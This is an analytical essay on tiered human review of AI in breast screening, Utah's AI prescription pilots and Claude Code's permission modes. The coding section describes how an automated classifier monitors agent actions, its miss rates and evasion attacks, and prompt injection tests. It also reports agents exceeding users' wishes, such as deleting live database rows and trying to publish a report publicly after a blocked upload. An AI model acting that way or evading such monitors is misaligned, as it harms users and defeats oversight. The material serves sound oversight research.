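| One reader for every scored image | 43,470 | 48% | About 19 fewer |
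| Two readers for score 10, none for scores 1–7 | 15,881 | 81% | 6 fewer |

Removing the second reader from the high-risk images would be a bad choice, because it would save few readings and miss the most cancers. Adding a second reader for the low-risk images would be almost as bad. A second reader who reads 50 images an hour would need about three hours to find one more cancer among images that scored 10, 28 hours among those that scored 9, 90 among those that scored 8, and about 1,000 among the rest.

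By the same arithmetic, the single reader of the low-risk images spends about 100 hours on each cancer found. A programme that accepts this seems to have little reason to reject second readings at score 9, which would take 28 hours per cancer found. On these numbers, either the trial's cut-off was slightly too high or the low-risk images got too much attention. But the estimates for scores of 8 and below depend on very few cancers, and a handful more or fewer would change them a lot.

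The projection also covers only detected cancers. According to Lång and colleagues, 87–90% of cancers found at screening scored 10 in earlier studies with the same version of the software, but only 45% of interval cancers did. More than half of interval cancers therefore come from images that only one radiologist would read. Some of those cancers would have been invisible to any number of readers, but a second reader might have caught others, in which case the table understates the gain from a lower cut-off.

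Letting the software clear low-risk images alone, as in the last row, is the most tempting option because it would remove two thirds of the remaining readings. Lång and colleagues list it among the ways Europe could use AI, though they see ethical and legal uncertainties. Without the six cancers found in women with low scores, the AI group would still have had 238 detected cancers, compared with 203 in the control group. It would also have had 253 fewer false alarms, since 259 women with low scores were recalled to find those six.

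A programme in which radiologists didn't read low-risk images would need another way to learn about symptoms. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom radiologists recalled, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump, which the software doesn't take into account. The programme would also struggle to audit the software by sampling. If radiologists read a random 5% of the low-risk images, about 1,500, they would expect to find a cancer only once in every three such samples. Tracking interval cancers through a national registry would be more informative, but the results take two years.

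### Other programmes and trials

Studies elsewhere also generally find that AI helps, but the size of the gain varies. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes a non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17%, reading fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%, and another in which detection rose by 18%. Such studies can mislead if the women, equipment or radiologists differed between the groups.

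Hernström and colleagues compare their result with three earlier studies. In Spain, two readers with AI support found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.7 in a matched historical group, but this did not reduce the number of readings. In Sweden and Hungary, studies compared ways of reading the same women's images. One radiologist with AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists without AI, a much smaller gain than MASAI's 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software or the way radiologists used it may explain the difference.

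*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the two radiologists in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, couldn't see the AI's results. This difference from MASAI matters for oversight because a reassuring AI result couldn't lead a radiologist to pass an image. The AI could still raise a suspicion, because a case that scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

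A cut-off can also trigger further checks after radiologists have read the images. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial that invited women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Such a tier is partly meant to find cancers the radiologists missed, so it adds work rather than saving it. Offering everyone an MRI scan is impractical because staff are scarce and scanners are expensive.

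### Should a person and an AI judge the same case?

All these arrangements combine a radiologist's judgement with the software's, either on the screen or in a meeting. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine the two. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

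The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, helped them a little. A perfect combination of the radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone, so some useful information went unused.

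On average, the gains and losses from AI predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They improved the assessments of radiologists who were uncertain, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own view. Suppose a radiologist suspects a problem because of a faint shadow on the X-ray, and the AI flags the same shadow. The flag adds little new evidence, but the radiologist takes it as a second opinion and becomes too sure. Counting the same evidence twice in this way can make the radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without AI, while giving the AI too little weight can only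 lose some of its benefit.

If radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, these results suggest that the best policy is to give most cases entirely to either the radiologist or the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol later argued for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI. Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

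Agarwal and colleagues isolated the effect of showing a prediction, while MASAI changed several things at once, so their results may not conflict. Every image in MASAI's AI group went to a radiologist who could see the score, and detection rose. But the trial also changed the number of readers, showed them marks, and told them to recall most women with scores in the top 1%, so nobody can tell which change raised detection. A third group whose readers couldn't see the scores would have helped. MASAI did have the better standard for judging accuracy, because a biopsy is more reliable than five specialists' opinions.

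### Choosing which cases to automate

Separating the roles requires a rule for who gets which case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed one and tested it on fact-checking, which ordinary people can do online. An AI gave each statement a probability *x* of being true. The researchers measured how often people were right when they could see *x*, and called this *V*(*x*). The AI should decide alone wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, which is how often people would be right if they always followed the AI.

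For example, when the AI put the chance at 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so leaving the decision to the AI would have been better. People were worth asking when the AI's estimate was between 33% and 69%. At 57%, for instance, they were right about 64% of the time. They also took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split.

In a second experiment, new participants worked under several policies, with these results:

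| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the benefit. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But if a rule required people to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability was clearly worthwhile.

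The fact-checkers in this study mainly gave too much weight to their own judgement, while the radiologists had mainly given too little to the AI. On a scale where 1 is the proper weight for independent evidence, the fact-checkers gave themselves 1.6 and the AI 0.8, whereas the radiologists had given themselves 0.87 and the AI 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. A rule for dividing cases should therefore be based on tests of the people who will do the work.

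It also needs regular updating. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and the best policy sent 45.5% of the statements to people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, that share would fall to 13.9%, and involving people would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over AI alone. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

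Applying the rule to MASAI would remove the radiologist from the low-risk images, where the AI is most confident. But the rule counts every mistake equally, which a screening programme can't do. Among images with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists found six cancers and raised 253 false alarms. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, their readings were worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 42 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would say it is, although a recall can mean weeks of worry and sometimes a biopsy. A programme has to settle on that ratio before it can decide which images the AI may clear alone.

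### Will the results last, and will they travel?

Lång and colleagues concluded that showing the score had not introduced a harmful bias, because false positives didn't rise. That checks for only one kind of bias, since a reader who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers. The interval cancer results are more reassuring, but they come from less than two years of screening. Lång and colleagues also warn that proof of safety could make readers rely on AI too much.

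*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides some evidence from another part of radiology of how readers change over time. It followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is right.

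Even attentive radiologists may make poorer use of what they know when they work with AI. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an experiment with chest X-rays, found that clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable, but that this pattern reversed once they also saw AI predictions. This weakens the common argument that a person should be involved in every case because they know things the software doesn't.

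MASAI's results also come from only one version of one program, one make of X-ray machine and one reading centre, where most of the radiologists were highly experienced. Swedish radiologists recall about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Screening detected fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, in the AI group than in the control group (31 against 40). The difference could be due to chance, but a cut-off would do harm if the software consistently gave one kind of cancer low scores.

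The same cut-off can divide images differently in different places or after an update. The maker aimed to put a tenth of images at each score, but in the Swedish safety analysis 7.2% scored 10 and 21% scored 1. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of a program gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. With the cut-off unchanged, the update would halve the share of those cancers that get only one reader. About 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with either version. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them, which is an easy way to check a cut-off before using it on patients.

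Loss of skill is harder to test. Bainbridge's argument that people lose abilities they no longer practise applies to a radiologist who always sees a score first, and especially to a trainee who has never worked without one. MASAI can't show whether this happens, because its radiologists stayed in practice by reading the control group's images without AI. The trial also let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read images alone, and a programme that has cut its readings by 44% gives newcomers fewer chances to gain that experience. Screening programmes could keep randomly assigning some images to be read without AI, or at least reserve some sessions for such readings, and compare each radiologist's results on them from year to year.

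## Prescribing in Utah: doctors' review is loosened in stages

In the MASAI trial, the number of radiologists who read each image depended on a risk score. Utah is testing tiers based instead on an AI system's track record. Doctors check every decision for the first few hundred patients, and only a sample after that.

The best-known of the newer pilots began in October 2026, when Nolla Health launched an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the service costs from $4.99 a month and can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

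An earlier pilot, live since January 2026, lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

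| Stage | Nolla | Doctronic | What a doctor's review can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | Stop an error before the prescription goes out |
| Review of every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Correct an error after the prescription has gone out |
| Sampling | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Show roughly how often errors occur |

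The first stage is human-in-the-loop. After that, no doctor has to act, but a pharmacist still dispenses the drug. Doctronic's renewals are labeled as AI-generated, and pharmacists can refer any of them to one of the company's doctors. A pharmacist may well spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but is unlikely to notice that a drug has stopped working.

The second stage spares patients a wait but doesn't reduce doctors' work, because they still review every decision. Their work decreases when they review only a sample. If Doctronic renewed one prescription each for 10,000 patients, doctors would review about 1,700 to 2,100 decisions, roughly 80% fewer than if they checked them all.

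Doctronic's pilot is far from that. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, with a practitioner authorising every request.

### The waiver and who is liable

Utah's prescribing laws assume that the prescriber is a licensed person. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax specific rules for a limited trial. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the field. For Doctronic, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which agreed not to act against the company for letting software authorise prescription renewals. The agreement lasts 12 months, can be extended once, and applies only while the company keeps to the agreed drugs and procedures.

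The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene. Utah can waive only its own enforcement, so the pilots also depend on the agency not intervening.

The Division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This seems fair, since in the later stages the doctor may not see the prescription before it goes out. The agreement protects the doctor's licence, but patients whom the system harms keep all their legal remedies, including suing the doctor. Doctronic has to cover any resulting claims against the two state agencies.

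Nolla's terms differ slightly from Doctronic's and give patients a less clear guarantee. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. But the clause preserving people's remedies mentions only people who are "physically harmed", and it makes an exception for the relief the agreement grants.

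The state may soon write stricter definitions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises draft language that the Office posted in November for the 2027 legislative session. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. By that definition, meaningful review ends after Nolla's 100th patient and Doctronic's 250th. Systems without meaningful review could still operate under agreements like the present ones, but no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue anyone who controls the system, including its developer, as they would a health care provider, and could recover the full amount from any one of those parties.

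### What a clean record can show

If a system makes an error in each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible after such a run, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

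| Patients without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a system with a 1% error rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 37% |
| 250 (end of Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 (end of Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,250 (end of Doctronic's second stage) | 0.24% | Under 0.001% |

After 100 cases without an error, Nolla's system could still be getting one prescription in 34 wrong, or about 3%. That record is weak evidence for removing advance approval, and the possible error rate is a good reason to keep reviewing every decision for the next 400 patients. A single error would raise the upper bound on the error rate to 4.7% after 100 cases and 0.95% after 500.

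The bounds also assume that doctors notice every error. If they catch only a fraction *h* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *h*). For 500 cases with no errors found, the bound is 0.75% if doctors catch 80% of errors, and 1.7% if they catch 35%, the rate at which Skitka's students resisted false instructions.

Doctors are especially unlikely to catch errors caused by missing information. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, and the evidence is in a blood test at another clinic. If the patient doesn't mention it, the AI approves the renewal, and a doctor who sees only the patient's answers to the AI agrees. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the Doctronic pilot. Without that access, doctors can keep agreeing with the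 AI on cases both have misjudged.

Doctronic reports how often doctors agree with its system, but agreement is an unreliable measure of accuracy. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, and a disagreement may be the doctor's mistake. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them. A more informative test would have doctors decide some renewals without seeing the AI's answer and a third doctor settle the differences.

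The upper bound for patients on a particular drug can also be much higher than the bound for all patients. Doctronic's first 250 patients would average fewer than two per drug. If ten of them take blood thinners, a clean record leaves an upper bound of 26% for those patients. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, both law firms' accounts, describe the first stage as 250 renewals for each *class* of drug, which would give a bound of 1.2% for each class. That would be the better rule, but the agreement specifies only the first 250 patients.

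### What a sample can miss

If a doctor checks 20 of Nolla's prescriptions each week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, the chance that a week's sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In more than four weeks out of five, the sample would contain no errors. The doctor would have to check 300 prescriptions, which would take 15 weeks, to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 150 wrong ones would have gone out by then.

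A percentage sample can be too small to estimate the error rate when volume is low. At 200 renewals a month, Doctronic's minimum of 5% is only ten cases, but at 20,000 it is 1,000, which is plenty. At either volume, doctors who check 5% of renewals can correct at most about 5% of the errors. Sampling therefore helps in deciding whether the system should keep running, but it gives individual patients almost no protection.

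Rare, severe harm is even harder to detect. A system that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 has a 95% chance of getting through 500 patients without harming anyone. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, doctors would need to review 30,000 clean cases, which would take 29 years at 20 a week. Some harms also appear months after the prescription, when the reviewer has already marked the case as correct.

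Limits on the drugs therefore matter more than the record does. Nolla is restricted to topical treatments, which rules out isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Doctronic's list includes vitamin D but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a wrong dose of either can cause a major bleed or a stroke.

The threshold formula, *c* / (*h* × *L*), gives very different results for these drugs. Suppose a doctor's check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong acne cream causes $200 of harm on average, the check is worth its cost only when the error rate is above about 3%, so 100 clean cases are nearly enough to justify dropping it. If a wrong blood-thinner renewal causes $100,000 of harm on average, the company would need about 60,000 clean cases. Doctronic's pilot counts both kinds of drug towards the same 250 patients. It would make more sense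 to loosen review of vitamins early and keep doctors approving blood thinners for much longer.

### When the record lapses

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Doctronic promises "continuous improvement" in its proposal, with patients' outcomes feeding back into the AI's training and regular updates to its safety settings. These changes may well improve the system, but they make it unclear how many of the earlier cases still count. If Nolla replaced its model after the 400th patient, the new version would have handled only 100 cases by the 500th, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.6%.

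The company could test a new version on stored cases, as Lång and colleagues plan to do with mammograms. This works less well for a system that interviews patients, because the new version might ask a question the old one didn't, and the stored conversation would contain no answer.

A change in the patients has the same effect. Doctronic's patients must go online, verify their identity and photograph a label. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) warns that these steps could exclude people who use little technology. Early users may therefore be younger and healthier than later ones. Suppose the system errs in 0.2% of simple cases and 2% of cases involving many drugs. If the cases involving many drugs grow from 10% to 50% of the total and the software stays the same, the overall error rate nearly triples, from 0.38% to 1.1%.

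### Access, cost and the doctors' objections

Utah has good reasons to try this. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's own doctors costs $39. People can also come to harm when they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, so a fair comparison has to include the errors of the existing system. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. But many patients who miss doses forget their pills, can't afford them or dislike the side effects, so easier renewals would help only some patients.

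The staged design is also better than approving or banning the technology outright, because the state collects evidence while doctors can still stop mistakes. The early evidence, from about three months into the pilot, is modest. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the Office had no robust evidence of benefits. The company's analysis rated the system's disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the Office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm.

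The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

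The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The physician review is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but the reply doesn't address what happens once that review stops. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the board is comparing the AI with a standard that many doctors don't meet. Neither side gave an error rate for clinicians' ordinary renewals, which the state could measure by having independent doctors review a random sample of them alongside the AI's.

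### A rule for tightening review

Utah's rule for loosening review specifies the number of patients but not how well the system has to perform. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as how often the system agrees with doctors, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Division of Professional Licensing requires "consistent safety" before the pilot moves to its second stage. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that nobody yet knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis.

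The provisions for tightening review are vaguer. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. It can also modify the pilot or end it at any time, for any reason. Those are strong powers, but officials have to decide when to use them, and closing a service that thousands of patients rely on is a hard decision to make on the basis of two or three errors. A rule for returning to an earlier stage would give them a less drastic option. It would have to specify what triggers the change, how much review follows and how the system can earn its freedom back. For example:

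| Trigger | Review that follows | When it can loosen again |
|---|---|---|
| One serious harm that correct prescribing would have prevented | Doctors approve every prescription for that drug | After an investigation and 500 clean cases |
| Two errors in 100 sampled cases | Doctors approve every prescription | After 250 clean cases |
| A new version of the model | Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients | After 100 clean cases and a test on stored ones |
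| A new drug or group of patients | The new cases start at the first stage | When they have their own clean record |

These numbers are illustrative, and the state can do the same calculation with others. If the true error rate is 0.2%, a batch of 100 has under a 2% chance of containing two or more errors, so false alarms would be uncommon. If the rate has risen to 3%, the chance is about 81%. At 20 cases a week, though, each batch takes five weeks to collect, and reviewing more cases each week would give a faster warning.

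Such a rule also needs enough doctors to carry it out. If Doctronic grew to 10,000 renewals a month and each review took three minutes, full review would take 500 hours of doctors' time a month, compared with 50 hours for a 10% sample. A company with only enough doctors for sampling would have to pause most renewals until it found more. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner can't wait a few weeks, as an acne patient usually can, so the state should require Doctronic to keep enough doctors on call for full review before it lets the pilot reach the sampling stage.

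## Coding agents: from approving each command to automated screening

A developer who supervises a coding agent may face hundreds of small decisions a day, while a doctor in Utah's pilots reviews one finished decision per patient. The agent runs one command after another, and any of them could delete files or publish a password. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask permission for most commands by default. It now leaves most of that checking to a second AI model, and Anthropic has published figures comparing how often the model and people catch harmful commands.

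### Permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* defines them by what the agent can do without asking.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What happens to other actions if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads the project's files | They wait |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes the project's files | They wait |
| Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan | The agent edits nothing until the user approves the plan |
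| Auto | Whatever the second AI model lets through | The agent looks for another way |
| Don't ask | Reads files, and does what the user's rules approve in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Hardly any remain |

In Manual mode, the user is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because a command doesn't run until they approve it. In accept-edits mode, the user can read all the changes afterwards and undo them. In bypass mode, the user can still interrupt the agent, but only if they are watching. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in an isolated environment, where the agent can't damage the computer it runs on.

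Users can also write rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands. A narrow allow rule, such as one for running a project's tests, removes an unnecessary prompt, but a rule that allows any Python program removes nearly all protection, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were about as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

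Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found a similar drift, in which experienced users ran more sessions with no manual approval but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic notes that Claude Code required approval of every action by default at the time, so some users may simply have been changing a setting they had never wanted. The two trends are compatible because a user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing, while one who lets it run has to interrupt it.

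But people have to pay attention to interrupt at the right moment, and Anthropic found that the agent's longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than people can usually stay attentive when little happens. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

### How auto mode screens an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a safer alternative to bypassing permissions. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and Anthropic has since extended it to every plan. Users who had chosen another default could keep it, and sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

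Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with decisions by a classifier, an AI model that judges whether a proposed action is acceptable. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A forbidden command stops here, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let any program run.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder. Edits to sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, go to the classifier.
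3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

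Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions let through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

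The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the results so that hostile text on a web page couldn't influence the verdict. A version that included both did worse on the 52 cases. AWS, by contrast, recommends showing human approvers the agent's reasoning. Withholding the reasoning makes the classifier's judgement more independent, although two models from the same company may still share blind spots. The classifier also lacks useful facts as a result of these omissions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

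By default, auto mode blocks actions such as deploying to a live service, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and merging a code change that no person has approved. Anthropic divides these blocks into soft and hard ones, and users can override a soft block by naming the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a shared project's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

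A hard block applies even if the user asks for the action. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user can do this only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. Auto mode stopped a similar leak at Anthropic, when an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

When a command would delete the user's whole home folder, Claude Code handles it without the classifier. In a terminal, it shows the user an approval prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers.

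False alarms alone would seldom trigger the return to manual approval, because at a rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks. But when the agent gets stuck, the user has to judge a request about work they may not have followed for an hour. Bainbridge's plant operators were in much the same position when they took over from a computer.

The design saves a lot of interruptions. Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports that its similar classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats lead to any interruption. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Those users chose auto mode, so some of them may have been more productive anyway.

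### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's best evidence on catch rates comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

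The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Having these testers check the classifier's work would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%, because they stopped just six of the 116 commands that it let through. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer spends seven seconds on each prompt, which is about 10 cents of their time. Adding a developer no more attentive than the testers would then be worthwhile only if a dangerous command cost more than about $17,500. That is plausible for a company's live database but not for a student's weekend project. Anthropic still recommends that people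 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same. The decline looks like habituation, which explains only a small part of the failure because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions would have helped only a little.

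Developers working on their own projects might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and someone paid to finish a task has a reason to click through prompts. A developer may also recognise a command that would destroy a month of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, so its advantage on obvious dangers is probably real, though it may be smaller than in the experiment.

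Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, the agent did serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

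Flagged sessions are not a random sample of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, perhaps because the agent attempted more in them, serious harm would be equally common in both modes across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic could address the sampling problem by publishing the share of sessions in each mode that its system flagged.

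The company sells the product and benefits when customers let the agent work longer. An outside group could run a more convincing test by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the ordinary work of developers who consent to it.

### How often the classifier misses

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did far worse in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous scenarios than in Anthropic's own tests.

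| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their users' wishes | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

Researchers have also got past the classifier with attacks designed to evade it. The tests used more than one version of the classifier, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The true rate for cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

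The gap between 11% and 81% probably has a lot to do with the user's intentions. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on real cases, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. A user who wrote "clean up the PR" (the pull request) might or might not have wanted a force-push. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. The tester experiment couldn't measure that advantage because its commands were dangerous whatever the user intended. It gives good reason to trust the classifier over a tired person on obvious dangers, but little evidence about who does better on ambiguous requests.

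Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that an 11% miss rate still lets many dangerous actions through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The models' own resistance therefore explains most of the result, and the test is little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

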